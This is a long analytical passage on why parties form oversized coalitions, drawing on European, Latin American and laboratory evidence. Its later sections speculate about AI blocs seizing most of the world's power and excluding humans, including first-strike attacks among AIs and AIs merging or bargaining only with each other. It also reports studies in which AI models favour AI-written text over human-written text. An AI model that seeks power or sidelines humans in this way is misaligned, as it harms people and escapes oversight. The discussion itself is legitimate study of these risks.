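| Single-party majority | 16.5% |
| Single-party minority | 13.4% |
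| Multiparty minority | 10.5% |

Surplus coalitions are more common than minimal winning ones by only 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 cabinets. If we exclude single-party governments, which have no partners, and minority governments, which have no surplus partners, 52% of the remaining majority coalitions were surplus. In an earlier count of 17 West European countries, Paul Mitchell and Benjamin Nyblade (2008) found that 30.5% of all governments were minimal winning coalitions, close to Improta's figure.

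The size principle therefore describes these governments poorly, but size may still matter to the parties that form them. The five-party parliament has 16 winning coalitions, three of them minimal. If its parties picked a winning coalition at random, they would form a minimal one 19% of the time. Among actual majority coalitions, 48% are minimal. Riker's argument could explain the difference, but so could some parties' refusal to work together and the difficulty of reaching agreements among many parties.

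Countries also vary widely around this average. Nearly 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany were minimal winning coalitions, as were 60% in Iceland and 40% in Ireland. Improta found that type to be the most frequent only in these four countries. France had slightly more of them than Ireland, but it had even more surplus coalitions. In Portugal, 30.4% of cabinets were minimal winning coalitions and 13% were surplus coalitions, but about half contained a single party.

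Malta, Spain and Switzerland never had a minimal winning coalition. In Malta, one of two large parties normally wins a majority and governs alone, and Spanish parties also governed alone until 2020. Swiss parties, by contrast, share power so widely that their government always includes parties it does not need for a majority. A low share of minimal winning coalitions can therefore mean either that parties include more partners than Riker's theory predicts or that they govern alone.

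The average gives an Italian cabinet that lasted one year the same weight as a German one that lasted three, so countries whose governments fall often have more influence on it. France and Finland, where surplus coalitions are common, account for 138 of the 698 cabinets, while Austria and Germany account for 55. Improta's figures describe how often parties formed each type of government, which may differ from how much of the time each type was in power.

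### How the rule for counting changes the result

Kaare Strøm and Benjamin Nyblade (2007) found that about 22% of multiparty cabinets in 17 European countries between 1945 and 1999 had a party that could have left without ending the government's majority. This is about half the 44% that Improta's figures imply. The two counts cover different years and countries, which could explain part of the gap, but they may also use different definitions.

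Strøm and Nyblade's rule is the usual one, but Improta defines a minimal winning coalition as the smallest number of parties that can secure a majority. The two rules usually agree, but they can differ, for example in a parliament where one party has 40 seats and three others have 20 each. The three smaller parties can govern together with 60 seats, and they lose their majority if any of them leaves, so none is a surplus partner under Strøm and Nyblade's rule. Yet the largest party could have formed a majority with just one of them, so Improta's definition, read literally, would class the three-party government as oversized.

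Both rules are based only on seats in the lower house. If C and D hold 51 of 100 seats there but only 48 of 100 in a second chamber that can block laws, they may need E's votes to pass laws. *Bicameral Oversized Coalitions* (Klenke 2015), a bachelor's thesis that compares Belgium and Romania, gives the example of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which formed a coalition to regain the majority it had lost in the upper house. Anyone who counts only lower-house seats will call such a partner surplus if the leading party has a majority there by itself.

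A supermajority requirement has a similar effect. B and C have 66 seats, more than enough to pass ordinary laws but one short of the 67 needed to amend the constitution. If they bring in A, they will need its votes only for constitutional amendments, so whether A is surplus depends on what the government plans to do.

Parties also can't always count on a vote from every seat they hold. If a few of C and D's 51 members regularly rebel, the two parties may need E to secure a majority. A coalition like this is barely large enough to win votes, even though its seat count classifies it as surplus.

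Outside support causes the opposite problem, since a coalition can be larger than its cabinet. Under Improta's rule, only parties with ministers count as members of the government. If C governs alone with 26 of 100 seats while B and D vote for its laws, it is therefore a minority government, even though 91 legislators support it. Nearly a quarter of Improta's cabinets were minority governments, and some of them may have had support from larger coalitions than the surplus cabinets did.

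Each of these objections could make an apparently surplus partner necessary, but the evidence on second chambers suggests that a careful count would still leave more than a few real surplus partners. Klenke reports that James Druckman and Michael Thies found in 2002 that 38% of governments in ten West European countries with two chambers were oversized in both. These coalitions included more parties than they needed for a majority in either house, so a hostile second chamber cannot explain the extra partners.

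### Five explanations in one test

Researchers often test one theory of surplus coalitions at a time, which makes it easy to credit the theory with an effect that has another cause. For example, when a parliament has many parties, its largest party is usually small, and coalition partners may also find it harder to keep their bargains. A researcher who measured only the size of the largest party might conclude that it caused surplus coalitions, when the cause was actually the difficulty of keeping bargains.

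Volden and Carrubba dealt with this problem by comparing five explanations in a single analysis of 24 parliamentary democracies from 1955 to 1998.

| Surplus governments should form when | What they found |
|---|---|
| partners find it harder to keep their bargains | best supported |
| the largest party is small and far from the centre | mixed support |
| the existing policy is extreme | no support |
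| the government needs extra parties for an upper-house majority | no support |
| a party fills an ideological gap between two others | such coalitions exist, but apparently for other reasons |

Carrubba and Volden's own explanation, that an extra member keeps partners from abandoning one another's projects, did best. The prediction about the largest party came from Crombez, who had found clearer support for it in eleven democracies. Party size may have partly reflected other conditions in that earlier test, which would explain the mixed results in the joint test, but the larger set of countries could also explain them.

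Many surplus coalitions are connected, but this does not show that Axelrod's theory explains them, because a coalition can be connected without anyone adding a party to fill a gap. In the four-party example, X+Y+Z is connected although its surplus partner, X, sits at the edge. Neighbouring parties also often govern together because they agree on policy, so a connected coalition is weak evidence that its members wanted it to be connected.

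Other research suggests that second chambers do influence which governments form. Druckman, Lanny Martin and Thies compared the governments that formed in eight West European countries with 15,590 potential coalitions. According to Klenke, they found that coalitions with a majority in both houses were about three times as likely to form as those without. This does not contradict Volden and Carrubba, because parties that are large in one house tend to be large in the other, so a coalition can easily control both without a surplus partner. Leaders may prefer such coalitions when they are available but still be unwilling to give up ministries to create one.

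Even the best-supported explanation rests on indirect evidence. Published records don't show how hard it is to keep a bargain, so researchers have to look for visible conditions that should make it harder. Having many parties in parliament would be one such condition, because more people could then break each bargain. But with many parties, leaders also know less about what each one wants, and they can find small partners who will join for a single ministry. A link between the number of parties in parliament and surplus coalitions would therefore support at least three explanations.

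### Presidents and their cabinets

Latin American presidents stay in office even if their coalition loses its majority. They therefore have less need for extra partners as insurance against the government collapsing, though they still need votes to pass laws. Argelina Figueiredo, Júlio Canello and Marcelo Vieira (2012) counted more than 35% of the region's governments between 1979 and 2011 as having supermajorities.

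Under the usual test for surplus partners, however, only six of the 18 presidential countries had any oversized coalition between 1979 and 2012. Cabinets averaged 0.35 surplus parties across the yearly observations. Every oversized cabinet has at least one surplus party, and some Brazilian cabinets had several, so less than about 35% of the observations were of oversized cabinets. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a government can have a very large majority without a surplus partner, as B+C does with its 66 seats.

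Ministers' party membership is also less reliable evidence of a coalition in these countries. A president may appoint a party member for personal reasons, and the party may not regard that minister as its representative. Country specialists can correct some of the resulting errors, but deciding which parties belong to a presidential coalition still requires some judgement.

The evidence from 168 cabinets most clearly supports fragmentation and presidential power as explanations for surplus coalitions. Political scientists measure fragmentation by squaring each party's share of seats, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. This "effective number of parties" gives little weight to tiny parties, so the five-party parliament scores only 3.4. In Latin America, each additional effective party multiplied the odds of a surplus coalition by about 1.2.

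Presidents' legislative powers mattered more. An index of 14 indicators measured these powers, including how easily a president can veto laws or issue decrees. Other things being equal, a president with the greatest powers in the region was about 32 percentage points more likely to have a surplus coalition than one with the least.

This result is hard to explain by insurance alone. A president who can control the agenda and hold partners to their agreements should need fewer spare coalition members. But the same powers also make a large coalition easier to run, and in Latin America this second effect seems to have mattered more. The evidence also contradicts some scholars' expectation that strong presidents would ignore congress and govern by decree with few partners.

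The evidence here also goes against Crombez's prediction. Presidents were less likely to form surplus coalitions when their parties were far from the average position in congress, and more likely to when their parties were large. The second result is partly arithmetic, because any partner is surplus if the president's party already has a majority. Crombez's theory also assumes that a government falls when it loses its majority, so these results limit where the theory applies but don't refute it for parliamentary systems.

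Surplus coalitions were no more common in countries across the region with two chambers or higher thresholds for constitutional change. That comparison is crude because a president who never tries to change the constitution has no reason to care about the threshold. Monthly records from Brazil between 1989 and 2010 allow a better test because they show what congress was voting on.

| Condition in Brazil | Effect on surplus coalitions |
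|---|---|
| More votes that require a supermajority | up to 10 percentage points more likely |
| Larger gap between the government's seat shares in the two houses | up to 27 percentage points more likely |
| Less disciplined governing parties | no clear effect |
| A more popular president | no clear effect |

The first result fits the idea that presidents add partners when they want to pass reforms. It also held when the comparison used votes from one, two or three months earlier, so it does not depend on events in the same month.

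The result for the two houses is harder to interpret. The measure doesn't distinguish a government with too few senators from one with too few deputies, and only the first has a reason to take on partners it doesn't need in the lower house. The surplus coalition may also be the cause of the gap between the houses, since adding a party that is strong in one house can widen it.

Brazil, which has a reputation for undisciplined parties, provides a direct test of the claim that leaders add partners because they cannot rely on members to follow instructions. A party's discipline score is the percentage of its members who vote as instructed minus the percentage who vote against the instruction. If 22 of D's 25 members obeyed and three rebelled, D would score 76. Surplus coalitions were not clearly more common when the governing parties had lower scores. This gives little support to Riker's explanation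 that leaders add partners because they are uncertain how many votes each one will deliver.

The regional results depend on relatively few countries, but leaving out any one of the 18 does not change the main findings. A country that had a surplus coalition one year also had one the next year about 65% of the time. Some of this persistence comes from the same cabinet staying in office, since the average cabinet lasted more than two years.

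### Several motives behind the same cabinet

In both regions, researchers have tried to infer leaders' motives from the conditions in which they formed coalitions. Improta found that the lead of surplus coalitions over minimal ones widened in 1970–89 and again in 2008–21, both periods of economic trouble, and suggested that parties then care less about ministries and more about sharing the blame. But Europe changed in many other ways between these periods, and four periods are too few to separate the causes. In Latin America, high inflation made surplus coalitions less common, possibly because parties were less willing to join a president in difficulty.

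A surplus coalition needs willing partners as well as a willing leader. Latin American presidents were more likely to have surplus coalitions early in their terms. Near an election, a party can gain votes by moving into opposition, so a coalition may shrink even if the president wants to keep every member. The president's motives alone therefore don't explain a coalition's size.

Tuttnauer examines why junior partners might value surplus coalitions in Israel, where such coalitions are the norm. If they value them because their backbenchers can rebel without bringing down the government, rebellions should be more frequent when the government has votes to spare. Records of more than 16,000 votes in the Israeli parliament, under ten coalition governments between 2003 and 2014, allow a test of this prediction. But more frequent rebellions would also fit another explanation, that leaders add partners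 in advance because they expect trouble from backbenchers. The Brazilian results give some reason to doubt this second explanation, at least in Brazil, because poor discipline did not lead presidents to form surplus coalitions.

Some conditions may also lead to surplus coalitions only in combination. A parliament with many parties might produce one only if the government is planning major reforms. Most statistical tests estimate the average effect of each condition and can miss such a pattern unless the researcher looks for it. Niikawa and Corcaci propose reassessing the theories with qualitative comparative analysis in *Re-evaluating the Theoretical Progress of Oversized Coalition Models*. Researchers using this method record which conditions are present in each case and look for combinations that regularly occur with the outcome.

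A better account of the conditions would still leave some motives indistinguishable. A president who faces a congress with many parties and plans to amend the constitution might appoint a minister from a small party with similar views. The president may need the party's votes, fear that another partner will leave, hope to look inclusive or want to promote the shared programme. All four motives would produce the same entry in the data. Henke was able to say more about why the United States wanted partners in Korea because officials had written down their reasons.

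### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments remove many of these complications because the experimenter decides what the players can gain and what threats they face. Most use David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model. As in Volden and Wiseman's model, randomly chosen members propose ways to divide a sum of money until one proposal wins enough votes.

With five members, majority rule and no loss from delay, the model predicts that the proposer will offer 20% to each of two others and keep 60%. A member who refuses can expect 20% on average from starting again, so an offer of 20% is just enough to win that member's vote. Giving a third partner 20% would reduce the proposer's share to 40% when the proposal already has a majority. Even if delay reduced the sum by a fifth, so that each partner would accept 16%, the proposer would still want only two partners.

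Players mostly include only as many partners as they need to win. In all the experiments with this model up to 2018 that used majority rule and put proposals straight to a vote, minimal winning coalitions were the most common kind. They became more common as players gained experience. In three-person games, most groups also ended with a pair sharing the money when players could make proposals and vote in any order. The preference for small coalitions therefore does not depend on one player having a special right to propose.

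*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), Marina Agranov's survey of the field, reports that proposers usually take more than their partners but far less than the model predicts, even after many rounds. If this is generosity, most of it goes to the players whose votes the proposer needs, and the others often get nothing.

Talking makes the exclusion more systematic. When members of majority-rule committees can send messages before a proposal, they compete for a place in the coalition by privately telling the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer picks those who ask for the least, and nearly all successful proposals have minimal winning coalitions. If the rules require unanimity, members talk mostly in public and mostly about fairness, and the shares become more equal. Talking therefore helps members when their votes are needed but hurts them when they are easy to replace.

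Surplus partners appear when a proposal does not go straight to a vote. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared two rules in experimental five-member committees. Under a closed rule, members voted on a proposal as it stood, and players increasingly settled on minimal winning coalitions. Under an open rule, a randomly chosen member could first try to amend the proposal. Coalitions with extra members were then frequent, although the experimenters had designed the game so that theory predicted minimal winning coalitions under both rules.

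A cautious proposer might include more people under the open rule because this makes an amendment less likely. Suppose the committee randomly picks one of the other four members, who will support the proposal if it gives him a share and amend it if not. With two partners, the proposal has a 50% chance of reaching a vote unchanged. A third partner raises this to 75%, and a fourth makes it certain. Whether the extra safety is worth the money depends on the cost of delay, and the players seem to have valued that safety more than the theory predicted.

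Fehrler and Schneider found surplus coalitions for a related reason when a rival could buy votes after the first buyer had made its offers. Together, these experiments are the best evidence that threats to a coalition cause people to enlarge it, because the experimenter creates the threat, so a parliament with many parties or a habit of consensus can't explain the result. However, the players' exact numbers of partners and payments did not closely match the predictions.

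Resentment also affects who gets included. After a proposal fails, players tend to retaliate against the person who made it and those who voted for it. In the basic model, players don't retaliate because each round starts afresh. Proposers who expect retaliation have a reason to ask for less, and they may benefit from treating a future partner well even when they don't need its vote now.

An experiment by Guillaume Frechette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli added Volden and Wiseman's shared good to a bargaining game. When players placed a low value on private money, they put most of the budget into the shared good. When they placed a high value on it, they went back to paying for votes. They did not follow the model's odd prediction that, over a middle range, players spend more on the shared good as they value private money more. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that they spent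 substantially more on the shared good than purely selfish players would have. People who leave others out of a division of money may therefore still be willing to pay for something that benefits everyone.

These games still differ from politics in ways that favour small coalitions. An excluded player earns less money but cannot strike, rebel or appeal to the public, so the others have little reason to include that player for the sake of legitimacy or to prevent disruption. The players are also usually strangers with equal votes. They often form minimal coalitions when most reasons for including others are absent, but we cannot infer from this how strong those reasons are in a parliament.

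Laboratory experiments allow a sharper test of whether players care only about their own money. Yves Breitmoser and Jonathan Tan compared a game of repeated proposals with a game that ended after one. If the single proposal failed, each player received the amount they could have expected from continuing the longer game. Players who cared only about their own money should have behaved the same way in both games, but participants behaved differently. The results best fit the explanation that people care more about others once their own payoff reaches a level they regard as acceptable.

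## Whether AI blocs would deal with humans as possible partners

In the coalitions described so far, members already dealt with the partners they did not need. In the five-party parliament, E has no effect on who wins, but C and D can talk to its leaders, sign an agreement with them and expect them to understand it. AI systems much more capable than humans might not deal with us like this. They could then have good reasons to want extra partners but look for them only among themselves.

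### A weak party among strong ones

Suppose several AI blocs control most of the world's force and resources. A bloc may be one AI system or a group of systems that act together. The blocs are about equally strong, and none can dominate the others alone. Humans are much weaker than any of them. No constitution sets how large a coalition must be to win, so a coalition wins when the rest cannot stop it.

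If three blocs have 32 units of weight each, humans have 4, and 51 units are enough to win, any two blocs can win with their combined 64. Humans are therefore never pivotal, which puts them in the same position as E. If there are instead four blocs of 24 units each, two blocs have only 48, and adding humans brings them to 52. Any three of the five players can then win, so humans are pivotal as often as a bloc with six times their weight.

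This influence depends on an almost exact tie. If one of the four blocs has 30 units and the others have 22 each, the largest can win with any other bloc, and humans are never pivotal. A margin of 52 to 48 might also be enough to win a vote but not to end a conflict. In most versions of the scenario, humans would be a surplus partner at best.

### What would have to be true for humans to be included

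Humans could join a winning coalition only if several AI blocs survived and remained rivals. The blocs would also have to see humans as a party they could make agreements with, and humans would need something that at least one bloc wanted but could not take.

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine whether several blocs would survive. In their model, the first advanced AI attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can. It ends up alone if it finishes its attack before the second AI has caught up and prepared a defence. If an attack takes about 30 units of time, the second AI lags by about 15 and a defence takes about 3, a single winner emerges only 0.3% of the time. If the attack takes about 6 units and the lag is about 60, a single winner is almost certain. They argue, provisionally, that attacks will probably take less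 time than defences and less time than the lag. Either would be enough to produce a single winner, so their model gives some reason to doubt that a balance would arise.

A balance of power among AIs could also end by agreement. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that several AIs might jointly build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or might merge directly to avoid losses from competing. Humans would then have no rivalry to exploit.

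If the blocs remain rivals, they would arguably judge humans as they judge any other possible partner, by what they could contribute. Selfish AIs with different goals have no more loyalty to one another than to us, so this does not require any bloc to be kind. But possible partners may differ greatly in usefulness. For example, a bloc that needs 19 more units of weight cannot get them from a partner with 4.

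Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could have influence within a strategic coalition even if most of the AIs did not share human values. They compare humans to small states, which often gain influence through multilateral coalitions. Small states frequently owe this influence to rules that larger states have accepted. Luxembourg, for example, has less than 0.2% of the European Union's population but can block changes to EU tax law because the treaties require unanimity. Humans would need the blocs to accept such a rule, or to control something the blocs wanted.

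Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider whether some AIs would share human values and speak up for us. They suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of doing so. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would then be on our side, whereas a single dominant AI would have a 10% chance of being so. But the scenario here has only a few blocs. If each bloc independently has a 10% chance of sharing human values, at least one of three would do so 27% of the time, and at least one of five 41% of the time. The chances may not be independent, though, because companies that train their systems in similar ways could make the same mistakes.

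A friendly bloc could demand a place for humans as a condition of its support. This would help only if the other blocs wanted that support, and if there were three evenly balanced blocs, the other two could win without it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their preference for several AIs over a single AI is tentative, partly because a long conflict among AIs could make humanity a "civilian casualty".

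### Bargaining without humans

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to leave humans out of their agreements, even if the AIs remain rivals and need something like property law. Two AIs can agree not to touch each other's possessions without agreeing that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans. They don't need to include humans in the agreement if humans could not resist much. Human law similarly protects animals only as far as humans want it to.

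Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not distrust a partner for robbing humans, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. This comparison works best if the AIs never recognised human claims. But if a bloc signed a treaty with humans and later broke it, its rivals would learn how it treats a partner that can no longer hurt it. Blocs of similar strength might care about this, since any of them could become the weaker one.

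AIs would care less about this if they had a better way to judge one another, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they would have one. AIs might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to make their honesty easy to check. They might also oversee the building of a third AI that both sides trusted. Humans could not join such an arrangement because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them.

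This is a serious problem for any agreement in which humans rely on a promise. It matters less when the two sides trade in small instalments, because neither has to trust the other for long. People who supply a bloc with electricity, for instance, can stop when the bloc stops paying. But a supplier is not a coalition partner, and the bloc can end the arrangement once it has its own power stations.

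Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power there, even though nobody could say exactly how. But humans, unlike mice, can propose terms, understand a treaty and carry out a threat. The comparison therefore applies only if AIs are so far ahead of us that these abilities no longer matter.

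In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion from the more ordinary observation that powerful groups often exploit weaker ones together even when they hate each other. Ruthenis argues that this happens because the strong can negotiate with each other faster and more often than they can with the weak. Each negotiation is another chance to protect their interests, so the final terms favour those who negotiate most often.

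Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want. The tribe, which knows the land, offers to help one nation against the other and asks for little in return. That nation considers the offer seriously, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. To win an argument in one of these meetings, it hints at the tribe's offer. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the planned trap harder to spring. Once the rival works out what is happening, it makes a counter-offer better than any the tribe could have made.

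Suppose each meeting between the rivals has a 5% chance of producing a deal that replaces the one with the tribe. The tribe's deal then survives 20 meetings about 36% of the time and 100 meetings less than 1% of the time. If the chance is only 0.1% per meeting, it survives 100 meetings about 90% of the time. Frequent contact is therefore dangerous for the tribe only if the rivals can often find something they both prefer. Frequent contact also matters less if the tribe can deliver its help and collect its payment at the first meeting.

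Some experimental evidence points to a communication gap between people and AI. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI models and mixed pairs in a game where partners repeatedly described the same images to each other. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed conventions that the models did not adopt. This is a problem of adaptation, whereas Ruthenis is mainly concerned with how often and how quickly the parties can talk. Humans might deal with the difference in speed by sending an AI to negotiate for them, but they would need to know they could trust it.

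A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objects that it overlooks AIs that partly share human values. These AIs might ally with one another because they share a concern for humanity. AIs without this concern would then have to form an opposing coalition, which the commenter compares to the Axis powers in the Second World War. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany before doing much of the fighting for the Allies.

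The commenter's reasoning resembles Axelrod's idea that parties look for the partners with whom they disagree least. It holds only if more than one bloc cares about humans at least a little. It also leaves open whether humans would have any say, since a coalition whose members wanted us to do well could protect us without asking us to join.

### How the allies of rival colonisers fared

Ruthenis's story draws on the history of colonisation, which partly supports it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it gave up the land south of the Great Lakes. The treaty did not mention the Native nations living there, although several had fought on Britain's side.

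But rival colonisers also fought each other, which gave some local people room to bargain. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy dealt with both Britain and France, and each offered it gifts and trade to keep it from helping the other. Siam, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina, lost large territories to both powers but stayed independent. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their forces out of its central region.

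Some allies received lasting rewards. The Tlaxcalans, who helped Spain defeat the Aztecs in 1521, kept special privileges and some self-government for most of the colonial period. They were not a surplus partner, since they had provided thousands of soldiers for an expedition that began with only a few hundred Spaniards.

Other allies' position worsened as soon as the rivalry ended. After France lost Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back gifts to the Native nations. Several of them went to war in 1763 and captured a number of British forts, and Britain then resumed the gifts. Two empires no longer competed for the nations' support, but the nations could still harm Britain if it ignored them.

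The strong therefore do not always unite against the weak. But a party that can neither help in a fight nor do much damage can take little comfort from this history. Europeans far from home needed local soldiers, guides, traders and workers. AI blocs might need people at first, for example to run mines and power stations, but later stop needing them. Humans would start from a better position than the tribe in Ruthenis's story in one respect. AI systems learn from human writing and would emerge in a world where humans own almost everything, so the two sides would already be familiar with each other.

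### Humans as a neutral authority

Song's self-published essay *The Many Kings Problem* gives a different argument for keeping humans as partners. Song expects powerful AIs to disagree about where authority comes from, who may suspend the rules, what the rules mean and whose decision is final. Greater intelligence would not resolve these disputes, because it would also make each AI better at defending its own position. Humans could settle some of them easily because they created the AIs and people already expect certain arguments to end with a human decision.

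Song uses a result about combining judgements to support the claim that AIs will disagree. Suppose one bloc takes extra electricity during what it calls an emergency, and three blocs must decide whether this was justified. They agree that it was justified only if there was both an emergency and a need for the extra electricity.

| | Was there an emergency? | Was it necessary? | Was it justified? |
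|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | No |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure satisfying a few reasonable conditions can always avoid such inconsistency. Groups therefore give up one of the conditions, for instance by voting only on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. A panel of human judges would face the same problem, so the theorem gives the blocs no reason to prefer human judges to their own.

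Humans could serve as an authority even if they were weak. If every bloc expects the others to act against anyone who defies a ruling, each has a reason to obey, whoever makes the ruling. An arbiter without an army also cannot seize power. However, the blocs could get the same benefits from a coin toss, a fixed rule or an AI they had built together. Song argues that humans have an advantage over these alternatives where the blocs already recognise human authority, but accepts that this recognition could fade and that humans would be too slow to rule on emergencies that AIs must deal with at once.

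A bigger problem with the argument is that disagreement among AIs would not by itself keep humans safe. Song holds that AIs could not dispose of humans without unanimous agreement, which they could not reach. But a bloc could take land or electricity from people who cannot resist without everyone's consent, as long as it knew the other blocs would not stop it. Three blocs might disagree about almost everything and still each take a third of what humans own. Disagreement protects humans only if some bloc would rather defend them than let a rival take their property.

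Even if Song is right, humans would not be members of a winning coalition, because a neutral authority has to stay outside the coalitions whose disputes it settles. The blocs might also need only a small human court, in which case they would have no reason to look after the other eight billion people.

Song offers no experiments but gives two examples. Online platforms refer difficult cases to independent review boards, and systems that run on fixed computer code still need someone to deal with fraud and emergencies. People own and use these systems, which may be why they want people to have the last word. Song also doubts that lasting disagreement among AIs is likely under present conditions, because a few companies build the leading models, and merging or copying models could easily eliminate their differences.

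### How AI models choose between people and other AIs

Experiments can test whether existing language models prefer AIs to people when they have to choose, but the results cannot show how blocs of much stronger AIs would behave.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected descriptions that people had written of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models then wrote their own descriptions of the same items. The researchers showed a model both versions and asked it to recommend one, as a shopping or research assistant might. They also asked people to choose without telling them which version came from a model. These are the results for descriptions written by GPT-4:

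| Item | How often people chose the AI version | How often models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred the AI version for papers and films, so the models may have been responding partly to better writing. The large difference for products is harder to explain that way. But Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human judges, six for each type of item, and they call this part of the study preliminary. People and models chose the AI version of the films about equally often when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions.

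A model that prefers AI writing in general might treat all AIs as one group, while a model that prefers its own writing might treat other AIs as outsiders too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to separate the two preferences. On average, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points more than expected, given how much the models as a whole liked that text and how much each model liked AI text. This difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. Many choices also depended on which description came first, which was one reason for showing each pair in both orders.

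Results for job applications are different. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to those by people or other models, even when the content was of similar quality, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The reported bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. AI blocs that strongly preferred their own output might distrust each other as well as humans, whereas a shared preference for AI writing in general would put only humans at a disadvantage.

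Both studies concern text, and an AI could prefer a well-written offer without preferring the party making it. Humans could avoid the disadvantage by having an AI write their offers. A bloc choosing allies would also have much more to consider than how an offer is written.

In other experiments, researchers tell the models who belongs to which group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), 64 AI agents divided payoffs between their own group and another, where anything that helped one group hurt the other. In one version, the agents were told that the other group was entirely human. The study describes the agents' bias as belief-dependent, which suggests that it varies with what they believe about the other group.

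*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) suggests that AI agents' favouritism toward their own group can be weak when it means giving something up. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups handed out points over ten rounds. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models in the main tests favoured their own group because of its name. When the agents could keep points for themselves, the typical effect of the name fell from about 6 points to about 2.

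The agents also responded to behaviour. When they saw their own group treat everyone equally, their favouritism almost disappeared, and when they saw it favour the other group, they favoured that group too. When a member of their own group had been stingy to them and an outsider had been generous, eleven models sided with the outsider, while the four smallest sided with their own group. This is some evidence that AIs could judge humans by their conduct, but every member of both groups was an AI.

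AI agents do not always choose partners like themselves. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agents with assigned personalities chose among partners of equal ability. Conscientious agents mostly passed over others of their own type and picked vigilant or open partners. Humans also differ from AIs, but the finding may not extend to them because AI blocs would not be choosing among partners of equal ability.

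*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) did let ability matter. Six agents, built on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, formed teams to answer questions about mathematics, facts and logic. When agents received step-by-step instructions for comparing teams, they reached a stable arrangement, one that no agent wanted to leave, in 73.2% of trials, compared with 41.8% when they only stated a preference.

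In this study, a team's value is the average of its best scores in each skill, minus a penalty for working together that grows with team size. In one example, two agents produce 0.21 together, or about 0.10 each. Adding a third brings in a new skill but lowers the total to 0.07, or about 0.02 each. A newcomer who was worse than both at everything would not improve any of the team's best scores, but would still raise the penalty from 0.37 to 0.63.

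Humans could easily be in that newcomer's position. Guo and colleagues note that a weak agent may want to join a strong one that would rather be alone. However, under their formula, even strong agents lose a lot by working with others. The first agent in the example would receive 0.31 by working alone, three times its share in the pair. The study is therefore better evidence of whether models can compare teams consistently than of whether they would want a surplus partner.

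Experiments that include people have mostly examined how people treat AI partners. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people in small groups decided how much to contribute to a common pot and saw only what the group as a whole had done. Telling them that one member was an AI had no detectable effect on how much they cooperated. People may therefore be willing to work with AI partners, at least when they cannot see what each partner does, but in the AI scenario, the AI blocs would choose their partners.

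A closer test would give people a weak position among stronger AI agents and let those agents decide whether to include them. The researchers could use a measure from *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), in which three AI representatives bargain under majority rule or unanimity. The measure counts a harmful exclusion whenever the adopted plan leaves any group worse off than it would have been without an agreement. Applied to the human players, it would distinguish AI agents that only leave people out of a deal from those whose deal makes people worse off.

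## Which motives would keep humans in a coalition of AI blocs

Suppose several AI blocs of similar strength treat humans as a possible partner, although humans are far weaker than any bloc. Each motive for including a surplus partner would then apply to humans only under certain conditions. The strengths and probabilities in the worked examples are invented to illustrate how the arguments work and are not forecasts.

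### Doubt about which side is stronger

A coalition that is unsure of winning gains much from a very weak partner only if the contest is close. Suppose the margin between two sides (one side's strength minus the other's) is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so each side wins half the time. If humans join one side with a weight of 1, its chance of winning rises to 54%, a gain of about 4 percentage points. If that side already led by 20 on average, humans would raise its chance from 97.7% to 98.2%, a gain of only half a point.

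The side in the even contest could promise humans up to 7% of the prize and still come out ahead, while the side that led by 20 could promise only about 0.5%. Either would offer more if humans might otherwise join the enemy. In the even contest, a side would be 8 points worse off if humans joined its opponent than if they joined it.

| Standard deviation of the margin | Gain from humans if the sides are level | Gain if their side leads by 20 |
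|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.1 points | almost none |
| 10 | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

More uncertainty does not always help humans. When the sides are evenly matched, it makes a single unit of weight matter less, because chance is more likely to produce a margin much larger than 1. When one side leads, more uncertainty helps at first because it gives the weaker side a real chance of winning.

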